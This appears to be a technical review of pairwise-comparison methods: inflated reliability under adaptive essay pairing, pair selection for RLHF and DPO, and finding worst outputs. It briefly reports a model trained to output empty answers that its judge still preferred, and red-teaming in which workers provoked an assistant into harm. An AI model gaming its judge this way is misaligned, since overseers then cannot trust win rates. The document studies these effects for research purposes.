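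The method also produces far more answers than human judges could compare. On MathBench, it wrote 12 per cycle for 150 cycles, or 1,800 for each problem. Because the model's own preferences guide the search, Karlekar and colleagues warn that it will amplify any systematic bias in them, such as a preference for confident answers over correct ones.

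## Adaptive pairing of school essays and inflated reliability

DUEL-EVOLVE uses fitted scores to choose its pairs, then uses the same scores to name the best answer. Exam researchers had already found, in data from human judges, that scores can look much more reliable than they are when they help to choose the pairs.

### From paper portfolios to adaptive pairing

In comparative judgement, teachers or examiners mark student work by deciding which of two pieces is better, instead of awarding points. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) traces the method to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who used comparisons in the 1920s to measure how people perceive things such as loudness. In the late 1990s, Alastair Pollitt of the exam organization Cambridge Assessment explored its use in marking. Pollitt argued that a judge's personal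 standard cancels out in a comparison, because a strict judge and a lenient one can prefer the same piece even if they disagree about whether either is good.

The method was hard to organize at first. In a trial at Goldsmiths, University of London, six judges sat at a table with 20 paper portfolios and often had to wait for a colleague to finish with the one they needed. In a larger trial, reported in 2009, 28 judges, most of them teachers, used a website to compare about 350 portfolios of design work. A round-robin would have taken about 61,000 judgments, but the judges made 3,416.

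The software could skip most pairs because it used adaptive comparative judgement, which Pollitt described in full in 2012. It began with four Swiss rounds. After that, it fitted new scores after every round and paired portfolios whose scores were about 0.67 apart on the Bradley-Terry scale. At that distance, the better portfolio wins about two times out of three, and the judgment still gives 90 percent of the information of an even match.

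### Scale separation reliability

The usual measure of quality in this field is scale separation reliability (SSR), the estimated share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between pieces of work:

SSR = (σ² − MSE) / σ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the fitted scores, and MSE is the average of their squared standard errors. Verhavert, Furlong and Bouwer's *The Accuracy and Efficiency of a Reference-Based Adaptive Selection Algorithm* (2022) gives the standard error of a score as 1 divided by the square root of the sum of p(1 − p) over all judgments of that piece, where p is its fitted chance of winning. In the 2009 trial, the scores had a standard deviation of almost 3 and a typical standard error of 0.67, so the SSR was 0.95.

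Both σ and MSE come from the fitted scores, so anything that spreads the scores too widely raises the SSR, even if the order of the pieces is no more accurate.

### How luck stretches the scale

Adaptive pairing can spread the scores in this way:

1. An average essay wins its first few matches by luck, and its score rises.
2. The algorithm now pairs it with other high-scoring essays, some of which were also lucky.
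3. It wins about half of these matches. Against average opponents, that record would bring its score back to the middle. Against opponents with high scores, it seems to confirm that the essay is strong.
4. Unlucky essays get stuck at the bottom in the same way. The scores spread out while the standard errors shrink, so the SSR rises.

Suppose 20 essays are equally good, so that every judgment is a coin toss. The first round produces ten winners and ten losers. If pairing is random for nine more rounds, about 47 of the 90 new matches will be between the two groups, and each group will win about half of them. Counting the first round, the first-round winners will have won about 59 percent of the matches between the groups, which implies an estimated gap of 0.36 points if the essays within each group share one score. If an adaptive rule instead arranges only ten more matches between the groups,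 and these also split evenly, the winners' share is 75 percent and the estimated gap is 1.1 points. The other 80 matches are within the groups, so they can't correct the gap, but they still reduce the standard errors because the formula treats each opponent's score as known.

*The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) reports simulations in which adaptive pairing produced SSR values above 0.8 even from random data, where the true reliability is zero. With random pairing, random judgments would spread the scores by about as much as the standard errors, and the SSR would be close to zero. *Text Mining to Alleviate the Cold-Start Problem of Adaptive Comparative Judgments* (De Vrindt, Van den Noortgate and Debeer, 2022) cites a less extreme result from Bramley's full 2015 report, in which a true reliability of 0.70 could appear as an SSR of 0.95.

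### The same essays paired in two ways

Pollitt objected that Bramley's simulations did not represent real assessments, so *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017) tested the effect on 150 English essays from the GCSE, an exam that pupils in England take at 16. One group of English examiners compared adaptively chosen pairs, and another compared random pairs. The first group also judged a near-complete round-robin among 20 of the essays.

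Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, summarize the data, and the SSR values come from the final version of the study, published in 2019:

| | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs | All data combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 18 | 16 | 34 |
| Judgments per essay | 14.4 | 13.3 | 31.3 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 4.65 | 1.77 | 1.52 |
| SSR | 0.97 | 0.72 | – |

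An essay one standard deviation above another should win 99 percent of the time if the standard deviation is 4.65, and 82 percent of the time if it is 1.52. The adaptive data also had a higher SSR than all the data combined, although the combined set had more than twice as many judgments per essay.

Vitello and Bramley used the round-robin to estimate how far the adaptive scale was stretched. Correcting for this lowered the SSR from 0.97 to 0.84. (The 2017 version gave 0.82, and 0.70 for random pairs.)

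The corrected value is still higher than the 0.72 for random pairs. If both values are accurate, each adaptive judgment provided nearly twice as much information as a random one. But the scores from random pairs agreed slightly better with the principal examiner's marks, both for the same essays and for other essays. The study therefore doesn't show that adaptive pairing produced a better ranking.

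### Correcting the scores

For a given set of results, the Bradley-Terry fit produces the same scores however the pairs were chosen. Hamilton and Tawn explain that the bias arises because adaptive pairing makes extreme sets of results more likely. When two strong essays are compared, one must win, and beating a strong essay can raise its score so high that only many more judgments would bring it down.

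Most software already limits extreme scores, because an essay that wins every match would otherwise have an infinite score. The usual correction, which the platform No More Marking uses, pulls each score toward the middle according to the essay's share of wins. This has little effect under adaptive pairing, since both strong and weak essays win about half their matches.

Hamilton and Tawn recommend a correction that in effect adds a small imaginary round-robin to the data, in which every essay wins and loses equally often against every other. The correction's strength, α, is the number of imaginary wins per essay. They tested four corrections in several set-ups, simulating 1,000 assessments of each, with 100 items and 20 judgments per item. All four worked well with random pairs, but with Swiss pairs only the imaginary round-robin recovered the true spread.

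They also applied the corrections to the real essay data. The table shows the resulting standard deviations:

| Correction | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs | All data combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.60 | – | 1.52 |
| Based on share of wins | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Imaginary round-robin, α = 0.3 | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| Imaginary round-robin, α = 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

The setting that brings the adaptive data into line shrinks the random data too much, so no single value suits every design.

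Hamilton and Tawn prefer a bootstrap, which estimates the bias directly. It treats the fitted scores as true, simulates the whole assessment 40 times with the same pairing rule, and fits new scores each time. It then estimates the bias as the average difference between the new and original scores, and subtracts this from the original scores. In simulations this removed nearly all the bias, whichever correction they started with. But the bootstrap requires the exact pairing algorithm, and they couldn't try it on the real essays because the algorithm's specification wasn't available.

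### How the platforms responded

Digital Assess, the company that ran Pollitt's algorithm, found a similar problem in its work with the International Baccalaureate. Two groups of judges ranked the same essays on the theory of knowledge. The SSR was 0.95, but Kimbell reports a correlation of only 0.64 between the two rankings. Two mathematics studies with the same algorithm had correlations of 0.86 and 0.87, with an SSR of around 0.9. The inflation therefore varies with the task and the judges.

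In 2018, Rangel-Smith and Lynch recommended pairing pieces at least 1.5 to 2.5 points apart instead of 0.67. They also recommended waiting for 15 rounds with a 1.5-point gap, or 12 with a 2.5-point gap, before trusting the SSR. RM Education, which acquired the algorithm, adopted these recommendations in its product RM Compare. No More Marking went further and stopped investigating its own adaptive scheme.

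The wider gap loses much of the benefit of adaptive pairing. A match between pieces 1.5 points apart provides 60 percent of the information of an even match, and at 2.5 points this falls to 28 percent. Random pairs average about 50 percent if scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.9, which Bramley considers realistic. So a 1.5-point gap is only slightly better than random pairing, and a 2.5-point gap is worse. Bramley accepted the 1.5-point gap as sensible but asked Kimbell whether adaptivity was worth the trouble.

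Hamilton and Tawn argue for adaptive pairing because adaptive judgments provide more information and the bias can be corrected. Rangel-Smith and Lynch found in simulations that, when judges can distinguish the pieces well, adaptive pairing can reach a given true reliability ten rounds earlier than random pairing. The gain depends on the pool. With a standard deviation of 1.9, perfectly matched pairs could at most halve the number of judgments.

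Stopping rules add a further risk, because an inflated SSR can end an assessment too early, as De Vrindt and colleagues warn. RM Compare's *Fewer Comparisons, Higher Bar* accepts that the inflation was real, but advises users to plan for about ten comparisons per piece, watch the SSR during the session, and add more only if it is below target (0.8 for important decisions). The figure of ten comes from Kinnear, Jones and Davies's meta-analysis, *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, and is lower than the 12 to 15 rounds that Rangel-Smith and Lynch considered necessary. The advice therefore relies on the SSR when adaptive pairing may still inflate it.

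### Random starts and fixed opponents

Starting with random pairs reduces the influence of early luck but is somewhat less efficient. It is also not enough by itself. The algorithm in the GCSE study moved gradually from random pairs to the most informative ones, and its SSR still reached 0.97. De Vrindt and colleagues instead start with essays whose texts are similar, then give more weight to the fitted scores as judgments accumulate. In their simulations, this reduced the inflation and needed fewer judgments, but the method works only if similar texts tend to be similar in quality.

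Verhavert and colleagues compare new essays only with a reference set whose scores are already fixed. A lucky win can still raise a new essay's score, but it can't change its opponents' scores. In a test with International Baccalaureate examiners, they ranked 160 economics essays using mostly random pairs, with 30 judgments per essay. They then removed 20 essays and placed them again with ten judgments each. The standard deviation of those 20 scores was 2.23, close to the original 2.15. When the reference scores came from only eight judgments per essay, the standard deviation rose to 3.40. The method therefore needs a well-measured reference set, which makes sense if a project will reuse it many times.

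### Checks that don't depend on the fitted scores

A project can check whether the scale is stretched by holding out some random pairs, using their results neither to choose other pairs nor to fit scores, and testing how well the scores predict them. The round-robin in the GCSE study served a similar purpose, but a smaller set could have revealed the problem. If scores are normally distributed, a standard deviation of 4.65 implies that the higher-scoring essay will win 92 percent of random pairs, while the combined data's 1.52 implies 79 percent. With 100 held-out judgments, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, small enough to detect this difference. Those judgments would have increased the number in the adaptive study by less than a tenth.

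Asking two independent groups of judges to rank the same work is a stricter test, because it also measures whether the order is repeatable. It requires about twice as many judgments. The two groups also need separate pairing from the start, because if a project runs one adaptive session and divides the judges afterward, both halves contain pairs chosen from the same early results.

### Bayesian scores

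A Bayesian model starts with a prior, an assumption about how widely the scores are likely to be spread, which limits extreme estimates when there are few judgments. In *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) developed a version that gives a range of plausible scores and ranks for each item. They prove that it converges to the right scores under adaptive pairing as judgments accumulate, provided that the algorithm sometimes chooses a pair at random. The proof does not guarantee accurate scores after only ten judgments per essay.

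The tests used synthetic data, without human judges. Choosing the pair with the most uncertain result recovered the ranking best when noise was low or moderate. At the highest noise level, a rule designed to increase the separation between scores did better. With moderate noise, replacing 30 percent of the results with coin tosses had little effect on the ranking.

Jayasinghe and colleagues also propose a replacement for the SSR, called posterior separation reliability, which compares the spread of the estimated scores with their uncertainty. In their experiments it rose as the rankings became more accurate. But like the SSR, it is calculated from the fitted model, so it can be wrong if the prior or the model of the judges is wrong, and it doesn't replace a held-out set. This matters most when pairs are chosen to increase separation, because the selection rule then optimizes nearly the same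 quantity that the measure reports.

### What this means for comparing model outputs

The research on inflation concerns student work. The same problem should arise with model outputs, because the pairing rules and the Bradley-Terry fit are the same, but this is an inference. If so, a wider spread of fitted scores, or a higher reliability calculated from them, is not evidence that one feedback design is better than another. The Swiss simulation on 100 outputs avoided this mistake by grading each design against known true values. Comparing designs on real outputs requires held-out random pairs or a separate group of judges.

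Verhavert and colleagues note that the inflation may be a smaller problem when only the order of the scores counts, as it does when choosing one output to send to a user. It is more serious when the size of the gaps matters. For instance, a reward model trained to reproduce inflated gaps would predict that people almost always prefer one output when in fact they often disagree.

Active ranking largely avoids the problem despite being adaptive, because it draws opponents at random. An output with a few lucky wins therefore keeps meeting average opponents, and its share of wins falls back toward its true Borda score.

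## Choosing response pairs to train on

Projects that collect comparisons as training data usually pair outputs at random, and three experiments from 2026 disagree about whether another method works better.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute et al., 2026) reports that a system that chooses pairs by reward-model uncertainty matched ordinary RLHF with less than a tenth of the judgments. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026), a similar uncertainty rule was worse than random pairing for training a language model, while pairing a strong output with a weak one worked much better. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee et al., 2026) found no consistent benefit from active selection. Simulated or AI judges made all the judgments in these experiments.

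### Asking where the reward model is uncertain

Asghari's team at Google DeepMind trained a Gemma language model with 9 billion parameters. Their system works as follows:

1. For each prompt, the current language model writes 16 outputs, which form 120 possible pairs.
2. A reward model scores the outputs 100 times, using 100 small networks called heads on top of one large shared network. The heads start from different random values. They tend to agree where past judgments settle the matter and to differ where they don't.
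3. Each head predicts the chance that one output beats the other. The judge sees the pair for which these 100 predictions vary most.
4. After every 64 prompts, the system updates the reward model with the new judgments, then uses the reward model to update the language model.

This differs from the p(1 − p) rule in Swiss InfoGain, which favors any pair with an even predicted result. An even prediction can mean that the outputs are equally good or that the reward model knows too little to tell them apart. Only the second case gives it much to learn, and the variation between heads separates the two:

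| Pair | Predictions of the heads | Average p | p(1 − p) | Variance between heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copies | All 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar difference | Half 90%, half 10% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Obvious winner | All 95% | 95% | 0.05 | 0 |

One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral."

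The judge was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It gave each pair a win probability under the Bradley-Terry model, and a random draw with that probability decided the winner. The noise was therefore independent and the preferences never formed a cycle. The same judge was used to measure success, defined as the trained model's win rate against the starting model on 1,000 new prompts.

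With fewer than 20,000 judgments, the system matched offline RLHF with 200,000. At the Skywork project's prices, the human judgments would cost $2,000 to $14,000 instead of $20,000 to $140,000. The judges would have to work in about 310 short rounds, because each batch of 64 depends on the one before.

Extrapolating from fitted curves, Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold gain, with one million judgments matching one billion offline. For this to hold, the number of offline judgments needed to match the new system must grow 5,000-fold, from 200,000 to one billion, as the new system's judgments grow 50-fold, from 20,000 to one million. The experiment had only 200,000 training prompts, with one judgment for each.

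### How much online training contributes

The tenfold gain comes from pair choice together with several other changes. In offline RLHF, the starting model generates all the outputs, and training begins only after all the judgments have been collected. The new system instead collects judgments on outputs from the latest model, so the data stay current as the model changes. It also adds a small positive constant to each training signal, because performance eventually collapsed without it.

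The offline and online versions train the language model on different pairs. The offline version uses two random outputs, scored by the reward model. The online version also pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 outputs. These extra pairs need no judgments because the reward model scores them.

A fair baseline for pair choice has to include all these changes. Asghari and colleagues built one, an online version that asks the judge to compare two of the 16 outputs, picked at random. It differs from the full system mainly in how it chooses the pair. Its reward model also has a simpler head, but they found that a more complex one didn't help. They plot the win rates of both versions and conclude that online training and uncertainty-guided selection each bring enormous gains. But they don't report how many judgments selection saves compared with random pairs, and the saving could be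 much less than a factor of ten.

*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared offline training, online training with ordinary samples, and online training with active exploration on a summarization task. With a simulated judge, the active method reached the same win rates as ordinary online training with fewer judgments. The method also changed other parts of training, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of pair selection.

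### Pairing a strong output with a weak one

Melikidze and colleagues compared nine selection rules on the same set of about 60,000 prompts. Thirty language models, from 12 families and ranging from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, each wrote one output per prompt. The AI judge, Qwen 3 235B, scored each output on its own from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. In each pair, the output with the higher average score counted as preferred.

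Four of the rules don't use a reward model:

- **Random** takes any two outputs.
- **UltraFeedback**, named after a well-known dataset, has the judge score four random outputs and pairs the best with one of the others.
- **MaxMin** has the judge score all 30 and pairs the best with the worst.
- **DeltaQwen** always pairs the outputs of a large and a small Qwen model and assumes that the large model's output is better.

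The other five use a reward model with 20 heads, which gives each output an estimated score and a confidence interval:

- **InfoMax** selects the pair whose win probability has the widest confidence interval. This is close to Asghari's rule.
- **Double Thompson Sampling** makes two random draws of plausible scores and pairs the top output of each.
- **MaxMinLCB** finds the output with the best guaranteed chance against its most dangerous opponent, and pairs those two.
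- **Double Reverse Thompson Sampling (DRTS)** pairs the top output of one random draw with the bottom output of another.
- **DeltaUCB** selects the pair with the highest plausible win probability for one side.

Melikidze and colleagues used each set of pairs in two ways. They trained a language model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model. They also trained a new reward model. The table shows the average gain of the language model on four benchmarks and the gain of the reward model on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. Both scales run from 0 to 1:

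| Rule | Outputs judged per prompt | Average score, preferred and rejected | Language model gain | Reward model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 4.52 and 3.56 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| UltraFeedback | 4 | 4.75 and 3.81 | +0.036 | +0.287 |
| MaxMin | 30 | 4.93 and 1.61 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | 0 | 4.55 and 2.92 | +0.137 | +0.100 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 3.67 and 3.16 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson Sampling | 2 | 4.86 and 4.58 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
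| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 4.86 and 4.68 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| DRTS | 2 | 4.75 and 1.97 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 4.71 and 2.11 | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Double Thompson Sampling found good outputs, as designed, but the two outputs in each pair were almost equally good, so DPO had little contrast to learn from. InfoMax mostly chose outputs from small, older models, whose quality is hard to predict. Its winning outputs averaged 3.67, barely above the 3.56 average for losing outputs in random pairs.

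The gain from DPO rises with the difference between the two scores, up to a point. The three rules with differences of about 0.5 or less gained 0.016 to 0.023. Random pairing and UltraFeedback, with differences just under 1, gained about 0.04, and the four rules with differences above 1.5 gained 0.11 to 0.14. This fits Geng and colleagues' 2025 delta learning hypothesis that the difference between two outputs matters more for training than how good either one is.

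Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB worked better than training on 60,000 random pairs. More than half of DRTS's lead over random pairing comes from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, but DRTS also led on the other three. In five repeat runs, DRTS gained 0.114 on average and DeltaUCB 0.101, both still more than twice the gain from random pairs.

### The reward models tell a different story

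For reward models, InfoMax was slightly better than random pairing, and DeltaQwen was by far the worst rule. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that diversity matters more here than a large difference in quality. DeltaQwen's pairs always come from the same two models, so they cover only a narrow range of outputs.

Most of the other differences in this column are too small to rely on. InfoMax's lead of 0.019 is just below the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant. InfoMax also beat random pairing on two other sets of prompts but lost by 0.054 on the largest set.

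The leads of DRTS and DeltaUCB are uncertain too. In the five repeat runs, their reward models gained 0.277 and 0.282 on average, about the same as in the single run of random pairing. Tuning may explain part of the drop. The researchers tried up to 12 settings for each rule that uses a reward model and kept the one that scored best on the same benchmark, while random pairing had no settings to tune. The repeat runs may also have used settings tuned for DPO.

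### Other training methods and smaller pools

Random pairing did much better when Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with IPO or SimPO, two other methods that train a language model directly on pairs:

| Rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.123 | +0.166 |
| InfoMax | +0.016 | −0.264 | +0.013 |
| Double Thompson Sampling | +0.023 | +0.128 | +0.103 |
| DeltaQwen | +0.137 | +0.098 | +0.145 |
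| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.158 | +0.181 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.126 | +0.175 |

DRTS's lead over random pairing shrinks from 0.081 with DPO to 0.015 with SimPO, about as much as repeat SimPO runs typically varied. With random pairing, switching from DPO to SimPO improved results more than any selection rule did under DPO. But random pairing needed the full dataset to catch up, while DRTS and DeltaUCB approached their best results with far fewer pairs. These two methods may therefore still be worthwhile when the budget is small.

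The benefit of large gaps also depends on having weak outputs to choose from. With DRTS and DPO, the gain was 0.112 for the full pool of 30 models, 0.017 for the 15 largest, and 0.090 for the five largest plus the five smallest.

Large-gap pairs may not need a judge. DeltaQwen, which used no judgments, had the highest gain with DPO. If one output is obviously better, a human judge will usually pick it, so a project could train on such pairs without paying for labels and save its human budget for less predictable ones. But DeltaQwen produced a poor reward model, so this shortcut doesn't work for every purpose.

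The selection rules also started with an advantage, because their heads sat on top of a Skywork reward model already trained on a large collection of preferences. In a specialist field without a good reward model, the rules' first few thousand choices would probably be worse.

### Active selection from a model's own outputs

Oh and colleagues used online DPO, in which the model being trained writes all the candidate outputs. They trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The judges ranged from a small, weak reward model called DeBERTa to GPT-5.

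Their active method first selects the prompts on which the model's outputs are least predictable. Among the pairs for those prompts, it then selects the ones with the largest difference in implicit reward:

r(y) = β × log(π(y) / π₀(y)).

Here π(y) is the probability that the current model generates output y, π₀(y) is the same probability for the starting model, and β is a constant. The implicit reward is therefore high if training has made y more likely.

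The method, which Oh and colleagues call uncertainty-based, favors uncertainty only when choosing prompts. It chooses pairs with large predicted gaps, as DeltaUCB does, but predicts those gaps from a weaker signal. When training begins, the two models are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and the rule can't distinguish between pairs.

The results cover 27 combinations of task, judge and model, with three runs each. Random pairing had the higher average win rate in 17 and active selection in 10. With GPT-5 and its smaller versions as judges, random pairing had the higher win rate in all six combinations, by 3 to 19 percentage points. In two of these, the model trained with active selection won only 49 percent of the time against its own starting point, so training did not improve it by the judge's standard.

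Active selection also took 181 seconds per training cycle, compared with 9 for random pairing. This difference matters when an AI judge labels pairs almost for free, but much less when humans label them. If a cycle covers one batch of 64 pairs, human labels would cost $6 to $45 at the Skywork project's prices, far more than three extra minutes of GPU time.

The clearest benefit of active selection was stability. When Gemma-2B trained on harmlessness with random pairs, its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 10 points with one judge and 12 with another, but it barely changed with active selection. The large spread between runs suggests that a few runs collapsed while others were fine. Average accuracy fell by more than 9 points in six of the 27 combinations with random pairing and in three with active selection. With only three runs each, this is weak evidence that active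 selection prevents collapse.

A win rate alone can hide such a failure. In one example, Gemma-2B gave empty answers to all 16 sampled prompts after training, yet the judge used to train it still preferred its answers to the starting model's more than 70 percent of the time.

Oh and colleagues note that they tested only one active method, on models of up to 7 billion parameters and with prompts from two datasets. Their results are therefore evidence against that method rather than active selection in general.

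### Optimal design

A more mathematical approach treats pair selection as a problem in the design of experiments. It describes each pair by a list of numbers, z, that captures how the two outputs differ. A reward model then predicts the difference in score as a weighted sum of these numbers. The information in the judgments so far is the matrix

H = Σ p(1 − p) z zᵀ,

where the sum runs over all judged pairs and p is the predicted chance that the first output wins. D-optimal design selects pairs to make the determinant of H as large as possible, which shrinks the overall uncertainty about the weights. Adding one pair multiplies the determinant by

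1 + p(1 − p) × zᵀH⁻¹z.

The last factor, zᵀH⁻¹z, is the variance of the predicted score difference. D-optimal design therefore combines the p(1 − p) rule with a preference for differences that past judgments haven't covered. A related criterion, G-optimal design, minimizes the largest such variance across all pairs.

Suppose outputs differ only in accuracy and length. Judges have compared 100 pairs that differ by one unit in accuracy and 5 that differ by one unit in length, and p(1 − p) is 0.2 for all of them. The diagonal entries of H are 20 for accuracy and 1 for length. A new pair that differs by one unit in accuracy therefore has a variance of 0.05, and one that differs by one unit in length has a variance of 1, so D-optimal design selects the second pair.

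Asghari uses 100 heads for a similar purpose in a neural network, where this formula doesn't apply directly. If the spread of the heads matched the formula, the variance of their predictions would be about [p(1 − p)]² × zᵀH⁻¹z, which penalizes lopsided pairs even more.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) points out that a large variance doesn't always justify another judgment. Suppose one pair has an estimated score difference of 3, with a margin of error of 2, and another has a difference of 0.2, with a margin of 0.5. The first estimate is less precise, but its interval runs from 1 to 5, so the winner is already clear. The second interval runs from −0.3 to 0.7, so either output could be better.

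Their rule selects the pair with the largest value of

margin of error − |estimated score difference|.

This is −1 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second. A simple case has d unrelated pairs, one with a small score difference ε and the others with a difference of 1. To find every winner, a G-optimal method needs on the order of d/ε² judgments, while Zhao and Jun's rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and an ε of 0.1, that is 10,000 judgments compared with 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

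Zhao and Jun tested the rule on recorded human choices from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers. A fixed language model supplied the features, and the human choices trained only the weights. Over 50 runs, the new rule predicted held-out choices more accurately than random selection, D-optimal design and three other methods. When the resulting reward models chose the best of eight new outputs, the rule again tended to do better according to two AI judges, though some of the differences could be due to chance. Zhao and Jun leave open whether a better reward model of this kind leads to a better language model.

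Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025) did train language models in *ActiveDPO*. They used the same variance formula, but took z from the gradients of the model being trained, which show how a judgment on the pair would change the model. In each round, their method chose 50 of 3,000 candidate pairs, and a reward model trained on human choices judged them. Training on the selected pairs led to higher-scoring outputs than training on random ones across three models and two tasks.

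Lin and colleagues also tested the method that Oh's is based on, and it did worse than random selection on Llama-2. They suggest that large implicit gaps help at first, when many of the model's predictions are wrong and a judgment can correct them. Later, the method mostly selects pairs that the model already ranks correctly. They also note that selection methods tend to differ less for larger models.

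### Why the experiments disagree

The three experiments of 2026 differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Asghari and colleagues | Melikidze and colleagues | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments train | A reward model, which trains the language model | The language model directly, or a separate reward model | The language model directly |
| Candidates | 16 outputs from the current model | 30 outputs from 30 models | Several outputs from the current model |
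| Active selection favors | Disagreement between heads | Depends on the rule; large gaps work best | Unpredictable prompts, then large implicit gaps |
| Random baseline | Two of the 16 | Two of the 30 | Pairs from the current model |
| Judge | Simulated, with random errors | One AI judge that scores single outputs | Reward models and the GPT-5 family |
| Success measured by | The training judge | Separate benchmarks | The training judge and separate benchmarks |

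An uncertainty rule may have worked for Asghari but failed with DPO for Melikidze because they used the judgments differently. DPO trains the language model directly on the judged pair, so the pair has to show a clear contrast. Asghari's system asks the judge about uncertain pairs to improve the reward model, then trains the language model partly on the highest- and lowest-scoring outputs. The language model therefore also learns from pairs with large score gaps, without the judge having to compare them.

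Large gaps helped Melikidze but not Oh, most likely because their candidate pools differed. Thirty models of very different sizes almost always produce at least one clearly bad output, while several samples from one model are often similar. When Melikidze tested only the 15 largest models, most of the benefit disappeared, which supports this explanation. Prediction quality probably matters too, since Oh's method relied on implicit rewards rather than a separate reward model.

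The random baselines also differ in strength. Random outputs from the current model show what it gets right and wrong, so they may be useful to train on even without selection. A random pair from 30 other models may show mistakes that the model in training would never make.

Asghari and colleagues report large gains from uncertainty-guided selection for a reward model, but Melikidze and colleagues found InfoMax only about as good as random pairing for theirs. In Asghari's system, the same reward model chose the pairs and learned from them, whereas Melikidze and colleagues trained a new one on the finished dataset. This may explain the conflict, since pairs that resolve one model's uncertainty may be less useful to another. The judge could also matter, because Asghari's simulated judge gives random answers to close pairs, while Melikidze's gives consistent ones.

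### An experiment that could decide

The most useful test would repeat Asghari's online training with human judges and vary only how pairs are chosen. Judges would compare two of the 16 outputs picked at random in one group of runs, and the pair on which the heads disagree most in the other. With three runs per group and 20,000 judgments per run, the test would need 120,000 judgments, which would cost $12,000 to $84,000 at the Skywork project's prices.

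People who were not involved in the training would then compare the final models' answers to new prompts. If one model's true win rate against the other is 53 percent, about 2,200 independent comparisons give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Each group still needs several training runs, because two runs with the same rule can produce models of different quality.

Human judges could change the result in either direction. They may disagree about the pairs on which the reward model is uncertain, as the people who judged jokes did about close matches, so each judgment would provide less information than in the simulation. But they may also have preferences that the reward model has not yet learned, and comparing uncertain pairs is a good way to find them.

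AI judges would be enough to find out when large-gap pairs help. A project could test all 12 combinations of two candidate pools (30 models or the current model alone), three rules for choosing pairs (random, uncertain or large-gap) and two uses of the judgments (DPO or a reward model). Each rule would need the same amount of tuning and number of repeat runs. The large-gap runs should also include a version that skips the judge and accepts the predicted winner. If that version does equally well, the benefit comes from the outputs in the pairs and not from the judgments.

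## Finding the worst outputs

The large-gap rules in the previous section use bad outputs only as a contrast to good ones. In safety testing, developers look for the bad outputs themselves, because a model that usually behaves well may occasionally write something dangerous.

### Asking which output is worse

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues had 324 paid online workers try to provoke an AI assistant into harmful behavior. At each turn, the worker saw two possible responses and picked the more harmful one. Seeing two responses gave workers twice as many chances to catch a harmful one, and their choices became training data for a model that scores harmlessness. The researchers didn't define "harmful" and relied on the workers' own views. They note that the method also works with more than two responses.

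Raters have to judge harm rather than overall quality, because a refusal may be both the least helpful output in a pool and the least harmful. Ganguli and colleagues therefore collected helpfulness judgments separately.

In *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (Atil, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), pairs of students ranked three small models' responses to 984 prompts by harmfulness. Other projects use AI judges. In *HarmProfile* (2026), for example, GPT-4o-mini chooses the response with more actionable dangerous information.

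### What carries over from finding the best

A knockout finds the worst output if the more harmful output in each match advances. The earlier knockout bound still applies, with harmful outputs in place of correct ones. One tournament can also find both the best and the worst output. With 16 outputs, the first eight matches split them into eight winners and eight losers. Seven more matches among the winners find the best output, and seven among the losers find the worst. With error-free judgments, this takes 22 matches instead of the 30 needed for two separate knockouts.

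Active ranking finds the bottom k if it counts losses instead of wins. The number of comparisons it needs again depends on the inverse squares of the gaps, so it needs few to find an output that is much worse than the rest. Suppose 15 of 16 outputs are equally good and the last one loses 95 percent of its comparisons. The sum of inverse squared gaps is then about 70, compared with 1,870 for finding the exact top four in the earlier example.

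Dueling bandits that minimize regret are a poor fit because they soon stop showing weak outputs. Their comparisons reveal which outputs are bad, but not which is worst. An output with a gap of 0.4 to the winner adds at least 0.2 to the regret each time it appears. If total regret stays below 100, outputs at least this weak can appear at most 500 times in total, even in a million comparisons.

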